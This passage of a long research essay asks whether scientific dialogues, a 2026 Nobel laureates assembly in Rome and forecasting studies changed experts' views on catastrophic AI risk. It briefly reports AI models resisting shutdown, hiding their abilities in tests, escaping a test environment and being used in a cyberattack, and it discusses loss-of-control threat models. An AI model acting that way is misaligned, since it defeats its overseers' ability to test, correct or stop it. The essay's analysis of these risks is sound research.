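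He has since used stronger language. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he said that people had found a way to create a far more powerful species, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated" (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). In June 2025 he predicted that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people. Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* reports that he thought Shanghai, his birthplace, could become one of the world's most important centres for AI safety governance.

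Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar who advises China's State Council, signed his first IDAIS statement in Beijing in March 2024. He had chaired the science ministry's expert committee when it issued a set of ethical norms in September 2021, including one to "ensure that AI is always under human control". He had also co-written the October 2023 paper on extreme risks.

In July 2026 Xue gave an interview in Chinese to People's Daily, the party's newspaper, and Pekingnology translated it. He divided the risks into misuse, loss of control and effects on society as a whole, and called loss of control the most concerning. He said that if AI began to improve itself without human engineers, nobody could know what it might become capable of, and called this "a stage that must be avoided". That is more specific than the norm of 2021, and close to the first of the red lines he signed in Beijing. But he also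 said that a growing number of people in the industry were asking whether to pause, so he had more recent reasons for concern than a meeting in 2024.

The dialogues could more plausibly have influenced Zhang Ya-Qin. In May 2023 he told the state broadcaster CGTN that nations should put safety and responsibility above all technical and industrial advances (*AI safety and responsibility above all else*, 2023), a striking position for a former president of Baidu. CGTN's summary does not mention catastrophe, but five months later he signed a statement that did mention it. He may have changed his mind in between, or he may have already held the stronger view and left it out of a short interview.

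The other two are harder to assess. Zhang HongJiang signed the first three IDAIS statements, which shows his position from October 2023 but not what he thought earlier. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, led work in 2019 on principles that included safe and controllable AI. Those words are ambiguous, so this is poor evidence that she feared a catastrophe. In a February 2025 article in the South China Morning Post, she wrote about risks from future systems and wanted the leading AI powers to cooperate on them despite their rivalry. She also rejected Bengio's warning about open-source models. She accepted that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that outsiders can find their faults more easily. Many of the leading open models are Chinese, so she was also defending a national industry.

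Yao, Zeng and Xue each warned of catastrophe, or signed such a warning, before they signed their first IDAIS statement or in the same month. None of the six is on record as having dismissed the danger and then accepted it after a dialogue.

### Changes in research and company promises

Chinese research on the subject also began before the series. In 2021 Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University, and Huang Tiejun, a professor there who now chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), wrote a paper with five colleagues on controlling AGI. They thought an intelligence explosion would be catastrophic unless people took countermeasures. Logogram found the paper confused. For example, the researchers proposed evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AGI human values, then called the same thing extremely difficult in the next paragraph. Gao was nonetheless an influential advocate.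 As of 2024 he was the only scientist to have led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's top leadership.

In June 2023, four months before Ditchley Park, BAAI held a full day of talks on the safety of advanced AI, with Western scientists taking part. Two of its leaders later signed the Beijing red lines. BAAI's Huang had written about a machine "superbrain" as early as 2015, and he signed the pause letter in 2023. He has since said that people should build stronger shields instead of blunting the spear. According to Logogram, however, BAAI has not produced much safety research.

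Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, argued in July 2024 that researchers should urgently shift their efforts towards safety, a year before he attended the Shanghai dialogue. He has proposed a "45-degree law", under which safety and capability should advance at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other follows the diagonal.

In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a follow-up by Singer and colleagues, calls this a significant step for China, where researchers had done little on risks such as strategic deception. The tests used software from the British government's AI safety institute, which is more direct evidence of foreign influence than attendance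 at a meeting. The framework and tests came out at about the time the scientists met in Shanghai, so work on them must have started earlier.

The participants in Shanghai called for systems that are safe by design, and Zhou describes his laboratory's "SafeWork" projects in similar terms. Logogram examined the main paper, on a model called SafeWork-R1, and could not see how its training differed fundamentally from the standard method. Open Philanthropy had a similar worry about FLI's grant-holders, that they might relabel ordinary research as safety work.

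Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer of large models, appears to have acted after its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024. Two months later, at a summit in Seoul, it became the first Chinese company to join the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Companies that joined promised to set risk thresholds and take protective measures if a model crossed them.

Other companies' behaviour makes the meeting look less important. A senior figure from ByteDance had also signed in Beijing, but by June 2025 the only other Chinese companies in the Seoul commitments were 01.AI and MiniMax. The head of 01.AI had heard the scientists present the red lines but had not signed them, and nobody from MiniMax had signed. In December 2024 a Chinese industry alliance published similar commitments by 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Companies evidently made such promises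 whether or not one of their people had signed at IDAIS. Singer and colleagues added in their follow-up, written after the July 2025 conference, that none of the Chinese companies in the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them and that compliance elsewhere was patchy.

### China's counterpart to an AI safety institute

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the institution that the dialogues most plausibly helped to create. It launched in February 2025, during an AI summit in Paris. Its leading figures include Yao, Xue and Zeng. Fu publicly presented it as China's equivalent of the institutes that Britain and the United States had founded in 2023. Drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents, Singer and colleagues credit a small group of well-connected experts who had worried about catastrophic risk for years.

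Chinese experts campaigned publicly for an AI safety institute. At a BAAI conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically when Max Tegmark, who had signed the Ditchley Park statement, raised the idea. According to ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin called for one the following month. That September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that named a Chinese AI safety network.

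CnAISDA also used wording similar to that of the IDAIS participants. At the Paris launch, which Xue's and Yao's institutes organised, it circulated a document calling for scientific consensus on "risks and red lines" and for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. IDAIS participants had proposed red lines in Beijing, and early-warning thresholds in Venice five months before Paris. This similarity is the most specific evidence connecting the meetings with a Chinese institution, because a threshold short of each red line is a much more distinctive idea than a general concern for safety.

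The similarity suggests that some of the participants brought proposals home, but not that officials accepted them. The Chinese version is also weaker, since it calls for consensus on red lines and for warnings about dangerous systems but doesn't mention thresholds.

The idea of AI safety as a global public good took a similar route, from the Ditchley Park statement to a July 2024 report by several Chinese institutions, with Xue as lead drafter, and then to Venice. But the term is common in Chinese political language, so Xue need not have taken it from the Ditchley Park meeting. In the 2026 interview with Xue, for example, the journalist from People's Daily credited China with providing "global public goods".

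Singer and colleagues give more weight to governments than to IDAIS. They see the turning point as the British government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where China signed a declaration on catastrophic risk and saw two rivals announce safety institutes. Some Chinese experts then wanted an institute of their own. Singer and colleagues mention the Ditchley Park statement as one of several earlier signs of concern. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) also cites China's exclusion from the network the other institutes had formed, and says CnAISDA gave the country a way to claim a place among them.

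This would explain why CnAISDA has so few resources. The British institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. As of mid-2025, CnAISDA seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English, which would make it useful to foreign diplomats but not very useful to domestic developers. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* describes CnAISDA as a loose network without a secretariat, and suggests that the government may not have decided how to handle AI safety. An official from the National Development and Reform Commission, a powerful planning body, has confirmed that the government backs CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues think it does so mainly to take part in international discussions.

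### Official policy and the talks agreed in 2026

On 20 October 2023, eleven days before the first IDAIS statement, from Ditchley Park, the Chinese government published its Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for AI to remain under human control. Xue's committee, which included Zeng, had used almost the same words in 2021. The committee may well have influenced the initiative, but not through IDAIS. When a Chinese signatory's views match Chinese policy, the signatory may have helped write that policy years before signing anything abroad.

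Later official statements are more explicit. In July 2024 the party's leaders called for a system to oversee AI safety, in a passage on major threats to the public such as epidemics. The official summary of the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI mentioned "unprecedented risks and challenges" and a need for monitoring and emergency response. Singer and colleagues took this as a sign that the CnAISDA group might be influencing the leadership. Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference in July 2026 that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". These statements bring the leaders closer to what Yao and Bengio have been asking for, but they don't show where the leaders' concern came from.

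It is also hard to tell whether the dialogues influenced the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the body that sets China's cybersecurity and AI standards, issued version 2.0 in September 2025, two months after the Shanghai dialogue, and version 3.0 a year later. Version 3.0 warns that AI's self-improvement might outpace human control, and it lists deception among the risks. Both subjects are in the Beijing red lines. But according to MIRI, version 3.0 also covers industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, hid their abilities in tests or broke out of containment. The drafters could have reached the same conclusions from such reports without reading any IDAIS statement. An account from a drafter or a record of who advised the committee would be better evidence than the dates.

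In May 2026 Xi and President Trump agreed to begin an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Xiao (2026) noted in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two governments had last held official talks on AI in May 2024. IDAIS met in Venice, Shanghai and London during those two years, so discussion among scientists was evidently not enough to restart official talks. Xiao, who is deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that Fu leads, mentions IDAIS as one of the places where experts already discuss the technical issues, and considers the main obstacles political. She does not claim that the scientists brought about the agreement.

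They may have made it easier to use. Xiao thinks the most promising subject for early cooperation is preventing criminals and terrorists from misusing AI, especially for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The London participants drew up detailed proposals on that subject the month before Trump's visit. If officials adopt some of those proposals, the wording could provide the evidence of influence that is missing so far.

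China also has diplomatic reasons to talk about AI safety. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably be based in Shanghai. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, see a Chinese ambition to build alternative institutions for governing AI. A government with that ambition has a reason to warn about AI's risks even if it doesn't fear them.

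### Do the scientists speak for the government?

Sheehan wrote that China's decision to sign the Bletchley declaration could reflect real concern or "simply geopolitical maneuvering". The declaration imposed no new obligations, and Chinese officials had repeatedly worried that other countries would shut China out of international rule-making. He also quoted a long-standing party saying, "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". If leaders believe it, they will limit AI companies only when AI seems more dangerous than falling behind the United States.

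Some of the scepticism comes from within China. An essayist on the website of the Center for International Security and Strategy, Fu's centre at Tsinghua, wrote that experts meet, agree on the risks and sign declarations, but fierce competition resumes as soon as the panels end. The essayist had been troubled for years that even a threat to humanity's survival did not bring countries together.

Logogram replies to a harsher accusation, that Chinese scientists talk about safety to deceive foreigners. Most of the remarks quoted in the essay come from Chinese-language speeches and articles for Chinese audiences, which nobody promoted abroad. They would be a very inefficient way to mislead Americans, and their main effect has been on Chinese readers. This is a good argument that many of the scientists mean what they say. It doesn't answer Sheehan's doubt about the government, which can let professors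 express concern publicly while pushing companies to move quickly.

Remarks that go beyond official policy are more informative than those that repeat it. When Xue told People's Daily that people must keep ultimate control of AI, he repeated a principle Xi had endorsed. He took a greater risk by supporting the statement against developing superintelligence, because his government has made AI a source of economic growth. Zeng also supported the statement, and he told an American audience at Sanders's panel that nobody yet knew how to keep such a system safe.

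Logogram concedes that some Chinese experts may discuss safety mainly to join a global class of farsighted thinkers, and says this is more likely when their interest is recent and insubstantial. By that standard, Zeng is easy to believe, because he worked on safety before it was fashionable and has built tests for dangerous behaviour. So is Zhou, whose laboratory spends money on safety. There is less evidence that the company executives who signed in Beijing are sincere, and one of them came from RealAI, which sells products that make AI systems more secure.

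## The Nobel laureates' assembly in Rome, July 2026

The IDAIS meetings reached hardly any natural scientists. In July 2026 the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War brought together physicists, physicians and peace campaigners to discuss AI. Many of them had worked for years on the danger of nuclear war. They met for two days in the papal gardens at Castel Gandolfo, outside Rome, and presented a declaration at Rome's city hall on 16 July.

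Accounts differ on who organised the assembly. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which won the 1985 Nobel Peace Prize, writes in *Global Nobel Laureates Call for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) that it started the assembly with the Nobel Laureates Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War. Taboada and Torres Fonseca (2026), in *Nobel Prize winners sign the Rome Declaration*, name a Catholic foundation, Domus Communis, as the main organiser. Both may be right, since Independent Catholic News' *World experts to discuss peace and AI at Castel Gandolfo* lists twelve sponsoring organisations and names the foundation as their secretariat. The twelve, none of which works mainly on AI, include Pugwash, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, two Catholic universities and a Buddhist organisation, Soka Gakkai International.

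### From nuclear war to AI

Nobel laureates issued warnings at Mainau, Germany, in 1955 and 2024. After the 2024 warning, the physics laureates David Gross and Brian Schmidt proposed an assembly on the nuclear threat, according to Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025). It met at the University of Chicago in July 2025. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025) puts attendance at about 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts. UChicago News reported that 13 laureates and 40 nuclear experts were among those who issued the final appeal.

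AI was one of several topics on the Chicago programme. Panellists discussed its role in the systems that control nuclear weapons, and the final appeal called on states to talk more about its scientific, legal and military implications. The Rome assembly, a year later, had AI in its title. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026), a report for the Arms Control Association, attributes the laureates' concern to the accelerating development of AI and to growing nuclear dangers. In May 2026, two months before the assembly, Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal papal letter) calling for a global effort to regulate AI.

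The organisers had two purposes, neither of which required attendees to change their minds. According to Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026), they wanted to address the new existential risks that AI and nuclear weapons create together, and to build public awareness and momentum for reducing them.

They also disagreed about which danger mattered more. Adibuah (2026), writing for a Catholic news service, called the event a summit on "AI security risks", but IPPNW's press release was about abolishing nuclear weapons. Ruth Mitchell, who chairs IPPNW's board, argued that armed forces are already building AI into nuclear systems, that nobody can reverse this, and that the weapons must therefore be abolished. She saw AI as a new reason for abolition, which her organisation had supported for decades.

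In preparatory materials quoted by Clarke, the organisers wrote that humanity is embarking on "an equally dangerous AI race". The sentence appears word for word in the final declaration. The organisers had therefore written the comparison equating the danger of AI with that of nuclear weapons before the participants heard any talks.

### Who came and who briefed them

Most reports mention more than 200 participants and about 30 laureates. Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026) counts laureate organisations, such as IPPNW and Pugwash, among the 30. Independent Catholic News gave the figure of 30 before participants arrived, so later reports may have repeated the planned number. The table combines the reported totals with people named in press reports and participants' own accounts.

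| Group | Approximate number | People named |
|---|---|---|
| Nobel laureates and laureate organisations | 30 | Peace: Óscar Arias, Denis Mukwege, Maria Ressa, Juan Manuel Santos, Jody Williams, Muhammad Yunus. Physics: David Gross, Arthur McDonald, Brian Schmidt |
| AI specialists | 20 | Amir Banifatemi, Miles Brundage, Gary Marcus, Kim Stachenfeld |
| Others | 150 | Nuclear policy experts, diplomats, clergy, campaigners and former heads of government |

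Clarke adds that laureates in medicine and economics attended, but six of the nine laureates named here won the peace prize. Arias, Santos and Yunus had led governments, and Ressa is a journalist. The gathering was therefore less scientific than the term "Nobel laureates" suggests. None of the nine won a Nobel for work on AI.

About one in ten participants was an AI specialist. Banifatemi, a founder of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, spoke in the opening session. *Nobel laureates, experts discuss nuclear war and AI at Borgo Laudato Si* (de Carvalho, 2026) reports that one theme that day was AI escaping human control, and that the speakers included researchers from DeepMind and the Anthropic Institute. *The pope, AI and nuclear war* (Djinis) identifies Stachenfeld as a DeepMind scientist and Brundage as a former head of policy research at OpenAI. Marcus, a cognitive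 scientist known for arguing that language models are less capable than their makers claim, sat on a panel about AI in war (ANU, *Professor Toni Erskine speaks at Global Nobel Laureates Assembly*).

Many of the specialists worked, or had worked, for companies that build the most advanced models. They know those systems better than anyone, but a company can gain from making its product sound powerful and also from making it sound safe. Emelia Probasco, who spoke on the same panel as Marcus, wrote for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that speakers had only eight minutes each. That is enough time for a physicist to learn a specialist's conclusion, but hardly enough to check it. The working groups and closed meetings gave people more time to ask questions, though there is no record of what they asked.

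### Human authority over nuclear weapons

Participants in the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly adopted six principles in their declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). Under the third, an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The participants asked for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, so that people keep meaningful control. They also wanted nuclear states to carry out fail-safe reviews, which look for ways that a person or an AI system could manipulate or take over their forces.

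Some coverage made the treaty sound stricter than it is. Mares, in *Nobel laureates call pope's encyclical a 'clarion call'*, described the treaty as a ban on AI in nuclear launch systems. The participants asked only for a ban on reckless uses and didn't define "reckless", so a general who used AI to sort satellite images could call that use careful and still support the treaty.

The rule about the final decision also leaves out much of the danger. IPS Noticias' *De la era nuclear a la era de la IA* (2026) considers a machine that launches a weapon by itself a less immediate worry than a leader who acts under extreme pressure on information an AI system has produced. Suppose, for example, that a warning system examines 100,000 ambiguous signals, of which 100 come from a real attack. If it classifies 99 percent of signals correctly, it will identify 99 of the real attacks, but it will also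 raise 999 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm is real is then

99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 0.09

or about 9 percent. A president who knew only that the system was 99 percent accurate might feel almost certain of an attack. The president would still make the final decision, as the declaration requires, and could start a war by mistake.

Probasco made the related argument that a person in the loop is not automatically a safeguard. She drew on her experience operating Tomahawk missiles and the Aegis missile-defence system as a young servicemember, and on her later study of the American military's most widely used AI decision tool. She told the assembly that control requires training, certification, regular exercises and engineers who work alongside military units, and that a state "has already delegated the decision to the machine" if it won't pay for these.

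She also questioned the idea that AI must make war faster at every step, and argued that it could help prevent mistakes. She thought a system that simply told a soldier whether an attack was lawful would be highly problematic, but one that found the relevant evidence sooner could give the soldier more time to think about it. She imagined ten or more AI models proposing different scenarios, so that officers would have to confront their own assumptions.

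### The pace of development and loss of control

Under the fourth principle, the participants called on governments, companies and international organisations to "enable coordinated slowdown" of the most advanced AI development through shared mechanisms such as verification and internal and external evaluations. Neither FLI's 2015 letter nor the Asilomar principles had included such a request. The word "enable" made the request a cautious one, since someone who opposed a slowdown now could still want the means to arrange one later. The participants did not say how much development should slow, which systems the slowdown should apply to or when it should begin.

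AI developers soon made a similar request. On 29 July more than 1,300 of them, together with company leaders, published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that they might be close to automating AI research and asked the US government to support international work on the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. Clarke considers this request vague as well.

The second principle was the closest the participants came to a claim about loss of control. They said that nobody should start, and no government should permit, fully automated recursive self-improvement without the means to monitor and halt it. Recursive self-improvement is the process behind Good's intelligence explosion. The Beijing red line of 2024 had ruled out self-improvement unless people explicitly approved and assisted it, whereas the Rome participants would accept a fully automated version if people could monitor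 and halt it.

They did not say that such a process was likely, or that AI might escape its makers. The dangers they listed in the preamble were less time for human judgement in a crisis, unemployment, cyberattacks, information warfare and the concentration of power in a few countries and companies. They included "ungoverned AI" among existential threats only once, in a sentence asking for a shared collection of data. Asilomar's principle 21 was more explicit about catastrophic and existential risks from AI, although its signatories did not say how large those risks were.

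"Losing control" can also mean that people give control away, rather than that a machine resists its operators. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026) describes AI and nuclear weapons together eroding human control over decisions on which survival depends. Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, took a similar view. "It is not that the machine decides that it will become the boss," she said in IPS's *From Castel Gandolfo to Campidoglio* (2026), "it is we who programme these systems." Her remark suggests that the specialists' session on AI escaping human control had not produced agreement on that danger among everyone who spoke to reporters.

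### What the participants could judge for themselves

The sixth principle is about nuclear disarmament, and the AI specialists contributed little to it. The participants asked states to lower alert levels, give leaders more time to decide, improve crisis communications and end launch-on-warning, the practice of firing missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before anything has landed. These measures would make an accidental war less likely however fast AI progresses.

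A Nobel Prize in physics does not make someone an expert on nuclear weapons policy, which was the nuclear expertise relevant at the assembly. McDonald won his prize for research on neutrinos and Schmidt for work on the expansion of the universe. But Schmidt and Gross had spent the previous two years organising on the subject with nuclear experts, and specialists from Pugwash and other groups were there to correct mistakes.

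Judging the clauses on human control takes both nuclear and AI expertise. Nuclear experts know how little time a leader may have to decide and how past false alarms happened. They need AI specialists to tell them how often a model is wrong, how reliable its confidence estimates are and whether an enemy could deceive it. Ressa's experience as a journalist is relevant to information warfare, and an economist would be the best judge of the prediction that AI will "likely cause mass job loss".

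The laureates had to rely most heavily on the specialists when considering recursive self-improvement and the pace of development. Knowledge of nuclear physics doesn't help them judge whether an AI system can improve itself, or whether inspectors could confirm that a company had slowed down. Specialists disagree about the first question. A laureate could still support the clause on self-improvement without taking sides, as sceptics could with Asilomar's principle 22. Supporting a slowdown requires more trust in the specialists, because a slowdown could do harm even if the danger turned out to be imaginary, for example by delaying useful medical research.

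### Did the assembly change anyone's view?

Schmidt gave the most direct assessment of what people learned. "It's a very complicated new space," Clarke reported him saying of AI and nuclear weapons. "I think by bringing the groups together, it has clarified the risk." Schmidt, a physicist who works in neither field, did not say whether the risk now seemed larger or smaller to him, or what he had previously misunderstood. He came to Castel Gandolfo already interested, because he had helped to start the series and the Chicago assembly had discussed AI a year earlier.

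The other laureates' reported remarks contain even less about learning. McDonald said humanity faced a crisis and praised the encyclical as timely. After signing, Gross talked about nuclear weapons. According to Magyar Kurír's *Béke az MI korában*, he said the danger was much greater than thirty years ago and regretted that arms control treaties had disappeared. Ressa spoke strongly about AI, but her concern was at least ten months old, since she had presented a call for international red lines on AI at the United Nations in September 2025, as The Hans India's *World Leaders and AI Pioneers Urge UN* reported.

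None of these laureates said they had held a different opinion before the assembly. Some may have changed their minds in private, particularly those in medicine and economics, whose remarks the press did not report. The organisers do not appear to have surveyed participants before or after the assembly. A survey would have been unusually informative, because many of the guests had no professional stake in AI and may not have had a settled opinion about it.

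The assembly called for more dialogue about AI in Chicago and went further in Rome, calling for a coordinated slowdown. The change may reflect what laureates learned in between, but the organisers had also invited AI specialists and chosen a new theme, and AI had advanced. The number of signatures doesn't establish the reason either. Diaz-Maurin mentions "over a dozen" laureates who signed in Rome, fewer than the 30 in most attendance figures, but some of the 30 were organisations and others may have left early.

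Probasco thought the discussion would be more valuable than the declaration, especially if it spread beyond Rome. She noticed that the nuclear specialists formed two camps, one trying to prevent the use of nuclear weapons and the other trying to eliminate them. The declaration includes measures that both camps want, but it does not show how substantial their disagreements were.

### Criticism and follow-up

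Nikita Gryazin made the most detailed criticism in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026). He agreed that the nuclear and AI arms races affect each other, but argued that they need different remedies. States can reduce and eventually eliminate warheads, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology that armed forces already use for intelligence, planning and cyber operations. He also found the Chicago declaration more specific than the Rome declaration about keeping people in control and preserving time to decide.

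Gryazin wanted states to begin with modest steps while they negotiated a treaty, such as testing their hotlines, adding AI incidents to crisis procedures and notifying one another of exercises that involve autonomous systems. The American and Chinese leaders had affirmed in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but had not defined what this meant in practice. Gryazin proposed as a minimum standard that leaders must know when AI produced an assessment, be able to challenge it, and have the authority and time to ignore it. This standard would deal with the president's false alarm much better than a rule about who makes the final decision.

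He also cited a recent case in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and reached outside systems. He thought it showed that a developer's assurances about how a model will behave are not enough, and that several independent barriers should separate AI tools from anything they are not authorized to access. He did not think it showed that a language model could break into nuclear command systems.

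Djinis asked why a pope was leading these discussions when the responsibility belonged to political leaders. Schmidt answered, in Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026), that the Vatican could bring together people perhaps nobody else could, and that the pope could reach 2 billion people, while Schmidt himself might reach a million. Charles Camosy, a theologian who has attended meetings at Anthropic, told Djinis that AI companies had since shown more interest in a slowdown, but he called this "correlation rather than proof of causation".

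Clarke reports that the organisers knew the declaration would need urgent follow-up. Their most visible step was a website, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Sign the Rome Declaration on AI & Nuclear Weapons*, where members of the public can add their names. This fits Gross's belief that change will come from public pressure more than from political leaders. In the declaration, the participants supported the United Nations' scientific panel on AI and asked for more education, research and dialogue on international governance, but they set no deadlines and made nobody responsible for these tasks.

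In September 2026, 22 countries, not including the United States or China, signed their own declaration that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. Enikos' *AI* reports that they wanted mandatory tests before companies release advanced models, and would consider creating an international oversight body. They cited a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents as a reason to act, but did not ask for a slowdown. Enikos reports no connection between the declaration and the laureates' assembly.

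## Studies that measured opinion before and after discussion

None of the organisers of these meetings appears to have published a survey that asked participants the same questions before and after. FLI surveyed its Asilomar guests in advance, but about draft principles that it then rewrote. The nearest substitutes are three studies in which researchers recorded people's views on AI risk before and after they discussed it. Two of the studies ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the third ended in May 2023, so the participants had seen far less of AI than people have now.

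### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit that studies how well people predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in short-term forecasting contests. The rest were specialists, mostly in a particular danger such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics.

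*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the tournament's forecasts to estimate the danger from new biology, and describes how the tournament worked. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then debated online in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists, and everyone debated again and submitted new forecasts. In a fourth stage, teams could also read another team's arguments.

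According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers designed the tournament to reward both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. A correct prediction of extinction can't be rewarded afterwards, so on the most distant questions participants earned rewards for predicting what other forecasters would say. These rewards gave participants a reason to persuade others and to listen to them, which guests at a conference may not have.

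By the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI specialist put it at 3 percent. For a catastrophe in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were about 2 percent and 12 percent. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, says the two groups were meant to converge on good estimates. After four months, neither group had changed the other's estimates much.

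The researchers found this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as a statistician would, but less so if people look for support for what they already believe, and do so more freely when nobody will soon prove them wrong. They noted that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people would be. The same explanation could apply to the sceptics, whose forecasts for 2100 also couldn't be proved wrong soon.

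A more mundane explanation is that participants had to answer 59 questions about many kinds of catastrophe. A superforecaster who spent most of October on nuclear war may have spent only an hour or two on the AI specialists' arguments.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts on the 38 short-term questions that had answers by mid-2025 and found that the two groups had done about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the scores that language models reached on three standard tests.

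| Test | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The superforecasters had months to hear why the specialists expected faster progress, and would have answered these three questions more accurately if they had believed the specialists. But the specialists could still be wrong about extinction, which depends on much more than how fast AI improves on tests.

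### Twenty-two people who disagreed

In April and May 2023, FRI tried again with a smaller group and AI as the only subject. It recruited 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would settle the matter. The concerned participants were all specialists, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. They read each other's arguments, discussed them and looked for events that, if they happened before 2030, ought to change their minds.

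The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports how likely participants thought AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Between the start and end of the collaboration, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25 percent to 20 percent.

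The gap had shrunk by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. FRI did not count this as successful persuasion, and many participants did not attribute their changes in opinion to arguments they heard during the project.

The remaining gap was enormous. A probability of 20 percent means odds of 1 to 4, while 0.12 percent means odds of about 1 to 830. To get from the sceptics' position to the concerned group's, a person would need evidence about 200 times likelier in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't:

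(1/4) ÷ (1/830) ≈ 208

A good talk rarely provides evidence that strong, but it could still change the mind of someone who starts at 3 percent. Evidence only eight times likelier in the dangerous world would raise that person's estimate to about 20 percent.

FRI tested several explanations for the stalemate and found little sign that participants had failed to understand each other or hadn't tried. Different expectations about the next few years explained only a small part of the disagreement. One of the best questions the group found for narrowing it was whether, before 2030, independent testers would discover an AI system able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. FRI expected the answer to close about 5 percent of the gap, or roughly one percentage point.

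The two groups disagreed more about the longer term and how to reason about it. Sceptics gave great weight to humanity's survival so far, expected people to notice trouble and respond, and thought it would be very hard to kill everyone. The concerned participants put more trust in theoretical arguments about what a system more capable than people would do. These ways of reasoning come from years of work and reading, so it isn't surprising that two months of discussion left them mostly unchanged.

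The two sides were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would do humanity severe harm within the next thousand years. The median sceptic put the chance at 30 percent and the median concerned participant put it at 40 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Severe harm included extinction, a large fall in population and very low well-being. Many of the sceptics therefore thought AI could go badly wrong, but too slowly for people alive today to see it.

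The study has since appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025) presents it as an exploration of the limits of the method. Twenty-two people are too few for precise conclusions about how much anyone's opinion changed. FRI also chose people because they disagreed strongly, which makes persuasion harder than in a group with more moderate opinions.

### Gates's interviews with AI researchers

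Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, studied people much more like the mainstream scientists whom FLI invited. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers. Ninety-two came from a random selection of people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and the other five came through recommendations.

The invitation described a study of how researchers see AI and its future, and Gates deliberately left out any mention of AI safety. This was sensible, because an email about extinction would have attracted people who already cared about the subject. But few people replied, and Gates thought this had biased the sample towards friendly people. Friendly people may also be easier to persuade, or more willing to say they have been.

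In the interview, Gates asked the researchers for their opinions about the benefits and risks of AI and then presented two arguments. The first was the alignment problem, illustrated by an AI system capable enough to run a company. The second, which also appears in the research-priorities document, was that such a system would have reasons to resist being switched off. Gates asked the researchers whether they found the arguments convincing and whether they would work on alignment.

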